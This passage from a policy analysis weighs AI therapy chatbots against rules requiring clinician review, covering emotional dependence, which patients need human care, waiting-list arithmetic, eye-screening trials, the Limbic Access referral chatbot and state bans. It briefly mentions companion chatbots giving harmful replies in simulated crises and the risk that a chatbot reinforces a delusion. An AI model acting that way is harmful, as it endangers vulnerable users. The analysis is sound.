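Eric Horvitz, also writing in the Academy's collection, warns of a "mirage of mind", in which fluent replies lead people to believe that the software understands and cares about them. He thinks this could make vulnerable patients emotionally dependent on the software. Daniel Barron cites research suggesting that AI's inability to give genuine emotional support could make people with serious mental illness more isolated. These concerns are reasonable but mostly expert opinion. The Academy's chapter on vulnerable groups notes that long-term studies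 haven't shown how chatbot use affects relapse, or who is most at risk. Trials of two or eight weeks are too short to show either.

Bur's results suggest that therapy chatbots could reduce the risk by not acting as though they missed their patients. That behavior has little clinical justification if patients benefit more from agreeing on tasks and goals than from feeling close to whoever provides the treatment. Chatbot makers also shouldn't count heavy use as success. Woebot's Alison Darcy argues that a patient who recovers quickly and stops using an app may have had a more potent treatment rather than a less engaging one.

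The qualities that encourage dependence may also help people talk. *The Digital Mirror*, a 2026 review, mentions constant availability and consistent, non-judgemental listening as attractions of generative chatbots. Holly Dubois suggests in the Academy's collection that people with severe panic who are afraid to leave home may engage more readily with virtual treatment. Some people tell a chatbot things they keep from everyone else, as Sophie Rottenberg did. But Therabot users were only about as open as people are in human therapy, so the results aren't evidence that most patients disclose more to a machine.

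A disclosure that stays inside the software may bring relief without leading to any change in treatment. If Denise tells her chatbot that she has started drinking to get to sleep, her therapist needs to know, because drinking affects her sleep plan and medication. The chatbot could ask whether she wants to tell her therapist and help her put it into words. She would still have the advantage of talking about it privately first.

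### Which patients need a person, and when

The evidence for human contact is strongest for people with moderate or severe depression, and suggests contact also matters in post-traumatic stress disorder. Patients at risk of suicide need human contact for safety, whether or not it makes the exercises more effective. People with mild depression or straightforward insomnia can reasonably start with software alone. If Denise scored 17 on the PHQ-9, she should have a therapist for her depression even if software managed her sleep schedule.

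Severity is a better guide to who needs a therapist than whether someone belongs to a group that is more likely to give up. Tong and colleagues found that younger people, men, people with less education and people with jobs completed less of their programmes, but found no sign that guidance made more difference for these groups than for anyone else.

A conversation with a clinician at the start of treatment may partly replace later support. In the 2026 analysis of depression trials, the level of support made no clear difference when people had some human contact beforehand, such as a screening call. Without that contact, therapist support worked better than every other kind. However, this comparison is between different trials with different patients, and the diagnostic interview in Bur's trial didn't improve results. Getting the diagnosis right is still the stronger reason for an initial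 assessment.

When a patient's progress stalls, the service should contact them without waiting for a request. Only one trial of on-demand support in the 2026 analysis reported how many people used it, and only 7% did. Someone who is losing hope may be especially unlikely to ask. Bur and colleagues suggest measuring the alliance after two weeks and adding support, such as a face-to-face meeting, for patients who rate it poorly. Dubois describes a service for people with serious mental illness in which therapists adjusted how often they saw patients based on software predictions of symptom severity. Under a simpler rule, Denise's therapist would call her if her score hadn't improved after four weeks or she missed two exercises in a row. Nobody has shown that these limits are best, but a service could test them by randomly assigning patients to earlier or later calls.

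There is less evidence about the end of treatment. The advantage of guidance had faded by six months in Karyotaki's analysis, so weekly contact right up to discharge may not be the best use of a therapist's time. Levenson recommends checking later whether improvements last, and notes that many conventional treatments need occasional booster sessions. A chatbot has no natural last session, so Denise's therapist could agree with her when to stop using it and arrange a call for three months later. If her score is still low but she writes to the chatbot every night, they could discuss her continued use of it.

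## What each rule does to access to care

Denise has a therapist who can help her plan the end of her treatment. Many people have no therapist, and a rule that makes care safer for existing patients may make others wait longer for care.

### How many people go without

In the United States, 54.6 million adults had a mental illness in 2025, and 50.9% of them received treatment, according to the federal agency for mental health and addiction services (SAMHSA, 2026). About 27 million received none, including nearly 6 million with a serious mental illness.

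A lack of clinicians only partly explains why people go untreated. Among people who told SAMHSA they felt they needed treatment but hadn't got it, about 73% thought they should cope on their own, 61% thought treatment would cost too much, 48% didn't have time and 45% didn't know how or where to find it. In 2024 only 21% of untreated adults with a mental illness felt they needed treatment, according to the National Council for Mental Wellbeing's *Numbers Don't Lie*. Cheap software that is available at any hour could help with cost and time, but changing who reviews it won't bring in people who aren't looking for help.

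The shortage is still large. KFF's *Mental Health Care Health Professional Shortage Areas (HPSAs)* shows that 137 million Americans lived in officially designated shortage areas at the end of 2025. Those areas had enough practitioners to meet 27% of the need and needed 6,800 more. The official standard is modest, since an area generally qualifies if it has at least 30,000 people for each psychiatrist (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). The figures may also overlook psychologists, social workers and family therapists, so they are a poor guide to whether Denise could find someone to talk to.

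The shortage-area figures do allow a rough comparison of states. In July 2026, practitioners met 21% of the need in the shortage areas of Illinois and 22% in those of Nevada, the two states with the strictest bans on AI therapy. They met 48% in Utah, which permits mental health chatbots under conditions, but the Utah Department of Commerce estimates that shortages leave up to 500,000 residents without adequate behavioural care.

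Utah gives this estimate as a reason for its prescription pilots, but a person who has never seen a clinician has no prescription to renew. The state's better argument is that automatic renewals free clinicians to see people with greater needs. This improves access only if clinicians spend the time they save on new patients.

In England, children wait far longer for mental health services than adults wait for talking therapy. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2025-26* (2026) shows that 89.1% of people who finished a course of NHS talking therapy in 2025–26 had started within six weeks. NHS Alliance's *NHS Activity Tracker* (2026) reports that 417,996 children and young people were still waiting for a first contact with mental health services in the three months to April 2026. Half of them had waited more than 328 days, up from 280 a year earlier.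 A chatbot that speeds up adults' referrals to talking therapy therefore helps people who already have one of the shorter waits.

In England, 47.7% of people aged 16 to 74 with symptoms of a common mental health condition were receiving treatment in 2023/4, up from 24.4% in 2007, according to *Mental health treatment and service use* by Clery, Morris and colleagues. Most of that treatment was medication, and only 17.9% were having therapy.

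Poorer countries have much less staff time per patient. The median country has 13 mental health workers for every 100,000 people, according to WHO's *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions* (2025). About one person in eight worldwide has a mental disorder. At that rate, if each worker spends 1,600 hours a year with patients, each affected person could have about an hour and 40 minutes a year. Some low-income countries spend as little as four cents per person on mental health. In those countries, a law requiring a clinician in every interaction would effectively ban AI-enabled care for most people.

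But the widest gap is in care for psychosis, which reaches fewer than 10% of the people who need it in low-income countries and more than half in richer countries. These patients often need medication and sometimes hospital care, and a chatbot can't provide either. Relaxing the rules on human review would help people with milder problems first.

### Review time and the waiting list

Suppose a clinic's clinicians can do 100 one-hour assessments a week, and 120 people a week ask for one. The waiting list grows by 20 people a week. The clinic then gives 36 straightforward cases a week to software, which leaves 84 for the clinicians. Whether the list now shrinks depends on how long they spend checking the software's work.

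| The clinicians' part | Hours of work a week | Weekly change in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Doing every assessment | 120 | Grows by 20 |
| Approving each AI assessment, at 40 minutes each | 108 | Grows by 8 |
| Approving each AI assessment, at 15 minutes each | 93 | Shrinks by 7 |
| Reading a random tenth afterwards, at 15 minutes each | About 85 | Shrinks by 15 |
| No review | 84 | Shrinks by 16 |

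The clinicians have 16 spare hours for 36 cases, so the waiting list stays the same length if each review takes about 27 minutes (16 × 60 ÷ 36). If 200 people are already waiting, 15-minute reviews would clear the list in about seven months, while 40-minute reviews would push it past 600 within a year.

Most of the possible gain is available while a clinician still approves every case. Moving from no AI to 15-minute approvals improves the weekly change by 27 people, and replacing those approvals with review of a 10% sample adds another eight. Ending case-by-case review would shorten waits, but a clinic that can make review quick has less to gain from ending it.

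Quick review is hard to achieve. In Google's g-AMIE study, review took about 40% less time than a full consultation. At that rate, a clinician would need 36 minutes to review an hour-long assessment, and the clinic's waiting list would still grow by nearly six people a week. Clinicians might also miss more errors if they cut review to 15 minutes.

Clinicians could instead do every assessment themselves and use software to shorten the work. If the software saved 12.7 minutes per assessment, as the NHS referral chatbot Limbic Access did in one study, this clinic's staff could do about 127 assessments a week. The waiting list would shrink by seven a week, the same as if they approved 36 AI assessments at 15 minutes each. So a rule that every patient must see a clinician doesn't have to lengthen waits if it allows software to do the preparation.

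A margin of seven people a week is thin. With 15-minute approvals, the list would grow again if more than seven of the 36 AI cases needed a full assessment, or if the other 84 patients averaged more than 65 minutes each. Longer assessments are quite possible once software has taken the simple cases.

### What happened when software examined people's eyes

The clearest trials of access come from eye screening for people with diabetes, where software already gives results without a clinician. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to either an AI eye exam during a visit to their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye specialist with a scripted explanation of why the exam mattered.

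Within six months, all 81 people in the AI group had been examined, compared with 18 of 82 in the other group. But the AI group only had to sit in front of a camera in a building they were already in, and a clinic could have taken the same photographs and sent them to a human reader. The trial shows the value of an on-the-spot exam, but not how much of that value would remain if a person had to approve the result.

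The software found signs of disease in 25 people, and 16 of them went on to see an eye specialist. Wolf and colleagues compare this 64% with the 22% who saw one in the other group. The comparison favors the software, because people who have just heard that something may be wrong have a stronger reason to go. Judging by a retina specialist's check of the images, about 15 of the 25 were also false alarms. Finding the other ten may justify these false alarms, but each one uses up an appointment with a scarce specialist. At least one author works for the company that makes the software.

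A trial in Rwanda comes closer to measuring the effect of waiting for a human grader. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes how researchers screened 827 people and randomised the 275 whom the software flagged for referral. One group got the result immediately, and the other got it only after a person had graded the images. In the first group, 51.5% attended the referral appointment, compared with 39.6% in the second, a difference that is only just statistically significant.

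Rahmati, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, pooled this Rwandan trial with five American studies and concluded that instant results are the most likely reason for better attendance. They mark the trial down for a drop-out rate of 60.4%, but that figure is the share of the delayed group who didn't attend, the outcome the trial was designed to measure. Their main estimate, that AI screening nearly doubles the odds of follow-up, is harder to trust because it is lower than both their estimate for adults and their estimate for young people.

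*Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* describes a larger trial that planned to enrol 2,364 people. One group would get an AI result and counselling on the spot, and the other would get both by telephone, typically two to four weeks later. The Tanzanian health ministry collaborated on the trial and has committed to using AI in screening programmes in several regions, according to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*.

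If Rahmati and colleagues are right about the reason, review harms access mainly when it makes people wait. A grader who replied within ten minutes might lose very few patients. Wolf and colleagues report that the delay in Rwanda was only three to five days, but it seems to have lost about one in eight patients, who got no benefit from the grader's accuracy.

Outside trials the gains are smaller, but they have reached patients who had been going without the test. Johns Hopkins Medicine, a health system in Maryland, began to use autonomous eye screening in some of its primary care clinics in 2020. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* compares these clinics with the others between 2019 and 2021, using records of more than 17,000 patients. The share of patients who had their annual eye test rose by 7.6 percentage points more in the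 clinics with AI than in the others. Among Black patients it rose by 12.2 points in the AI clinics and fell by 0.6 points elsewhere. The health system didn't choose the clinics at random, so other differences between them may explain some of the gap. Only 54.5% of patients at the AI clinics had their test in 2021, compared with 100% in the trial.

### An AI front door to talking therapy

The nearest equivalent in mental health is self-referral by chatbot in England. In *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with a personalized self-referral chatbot*, Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024) compared NHS services that used the Limbic Access chatbot with others that didn't. Across 129,400 patients, referrals rose by 15% in the services with the chatbot and by 6% in the others. Among people from ethnic minorities, referrals to the services with the chatbot rose by 29%.

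This matters because treatment rates differ widely between ethnic groups. Clery and colleagues found that 18.4% of White British adults were receiving mental health treatment, compared with 8.2% of Black adults and 4.1% of Asian adults. The survey had too few people in some groups to compare only those with symptoms, so some of that difference may reflect different levels of need. The chatbot study wasn't randomised, and Limbic's own staff carried it out, but it suggests that some people find it easier to ask software for help than to ask a person.

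Referred patients still have to wait for treatment, though. If requests to the clinic in the example grew by an extra nine percentage points, it would receive about 11 more requests a week. Its waiting list, which had been shrinking by seven patients a week, would start to grow, and everyone on it would wait longer.

England's national figures show no sign that software has solved this, although about 40% of talking-therapy services use Limbic Access. In 2025–26 referrals were almost unchanged at 1.81 million, but those that led to a patient being seen fell by 3.3%, to 1.17 million. The share of patients who started treatment within six weeks also fell, from 91.6% to 89.1%. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Mental Health Services* (2026) counted 118,988 people still waiting for a first appointment at the end of 2025. Waits might have grown more without the chatbots, so these figures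 can't prove that the chatbots don't help, but faster intake can't make up for a shortage of therapists.

### Whether bans send people to ChatGPT

Critics of the Illinois and Nevada laws argue that people who lose access to a therapy app will turn to a general-purpose chatbot, which the laws probably don't restrict. If so, the bans would move people away from products built for mental health.

British surveys suggest that most people who use a chatbot for their mental health choose a general-purpose one, even though specialised apps are legal in the UK. *Demystifying clinical AI in mental health* (NHS Providers, 2026) reports that 37% of UK adults have used a chatbot for this purpose. Two-thirds of them, or about a quarter of all adults, used a general-purpose one. The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP) says people turn to chatbots partly because they are available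 at any hour, feel non-judgemental and give a sense of privacy. These reasons apply equally in Utah and Illinois, so a ban can't be the main reason people confide in ChatGPT.

It could still affect the minority who prefer a specialised app. Some companies blocked users in states with bans. Those users might have found a therapist, switched to another chatbot or given up on getting help. Only about a fifth of the official need is met in Illinois and Nevada, so finding a therapist was probably the least common result, although that is a guess.

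Switching can help or harm a person, depending on what they leave and what they use instead. In the simulated crises described earlier, the safest general-purpose chatbots gave harmful replies far less often than the companion characters did. Someone who leaves a careless therapy app for one of those chatbots may be better off, while someone who moves from a careful app to a companion character is probably in more danger.

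In BACP's own survey, 28% of therapists had noticed clients getting unhelpful advice from AI tools, and 19% of those who work with children reported cases of harmful advice. These figures can't show how common bad advice is, because therapists don't meet the people who were satisfied with a chatbot and never booked an appointment.

None of these surveys can show what a ban changes, because each describes a country without one. A proper test would compare Illinois with a neighbour such as Indiana, before and after August 2025. Researchers would need to know how many people in each state used therapy apps, how many discussed their mental health with general-purpose chatbots, and how many started seeing a therapist. OpenAI already estimates what share of its users talk about suicide, so it could presumably publish similar figures by state. Without such a comparison, the claim that bans drive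 people to ChatGPT is plausible but unproven.

### When software is the only care on offer

Easier access to AI could also leave poorer patients with no other care. An insurer might offer unlimited chatbot sessions on its cheapest plan and a therapist only on the expensive ones. Every member would nominally have access to mental health care, and the insurer could cite that in response to complaints about the shortage of therapists.

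Evidence that people with mild depression or insomnia can do well with software alone makes a cheap software-only plan more tempting. If ability to pay determined who got that plan, instead of how ill they were, the patients most likely to need care from a person would often be unable to get it.

Eye screening suggests that poorer patients can also lose out because a useful AI tool hasn't reached them yet. Clinics that serve rural, low-income and minority communities have been slower to adopt autonomous screening, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

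Experts disagree about how oversight rules should treat people with serious mental illness, who have a lot to gain and a lot to lose from AI. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection, Holly Dubois notes that more than half of US counties have no psychiatrist, and warns that limiting access to AI could hold back care for a long-underserved group. She wants trained people involved, but less often than many assume is necessary. Her example is Mindstrong, a service that enrolled more than 10,000 people with serious mental illness or a recent hospital stay. Its rural patients were especially engaged. But Mindstrong combined software with human care, so it is a better argument for having each clinician serve more patients than for replacing clinicians.

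Arthur Kleinman would restrict AI for people with psychotic disorders and for anyone at risk of suicide. He describes a real danger, since a chatbot could reinforce a delusion. But in a county without a psychiatrist, a restriction protects patients only if it comes with another way to get care. Otherwise they may use an unsupervised general-purpose chatbot.

The clinic example shows the effect on hiring. Once the waiting list is gone, a clinic that reads a tenth of its AI assessments needs about 85 hours of clinicians' time a week and is paying for 100. It could spend the other 15 hours on longer treatment for its most seriously ill patients, or it could cut the posts. If it cut them and then had to switch the software off because of a fault, it would have 85 hours for 120 requests, and the list would grow by 35 people a week, compared with 20 before the clinic had any AI. A funder could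 prevent this by requiring the clinic to keep enough staff to cover a breakdown, though that would give up part of the saving.

England's talking-therapy figures show no sign that online treatment is displacing therapists. Sessions of internet-enabled therapy fell by 3.9% in 2025–26, and the average course of treatment grew slightly, from 8.4 sessions to 8.6. Most of the online programmes predate generative chatbots, so this could change.

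Some people can't or don't want to use an online service. Older people already get the least treatment. Among people in England with symptoms, only 21.9% of those aged 75 and over were receiving any, compared with about half of young adults. The older group were also the least likely to report asking for treatment and not receiving it, so a service that relies on them to fill in an online form will probably miss many of them. Limbic's telephone therapy for Medicare patients doesn't need an internet connection, but it doesn't help people who dislike talking to a machine.

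Giving people a real choice between an AI assessment and a clinician can lengthen the waiting list. In the clinic with 15-minute approvals, the list keeps shrinking if at least 27 of the 36 people offered an AI assessment accept it, but starts to grow if ten ask for a clinician instead. A manager under pressure to cut waits therefore has a reason to make the clinician option hard to find, for example by putting the telephone number at the bottom of the page. A regulator could make that harder by requiring clinics to publish separate waits for a clinician and for an AI assessment, each broken down by patients' age and income.
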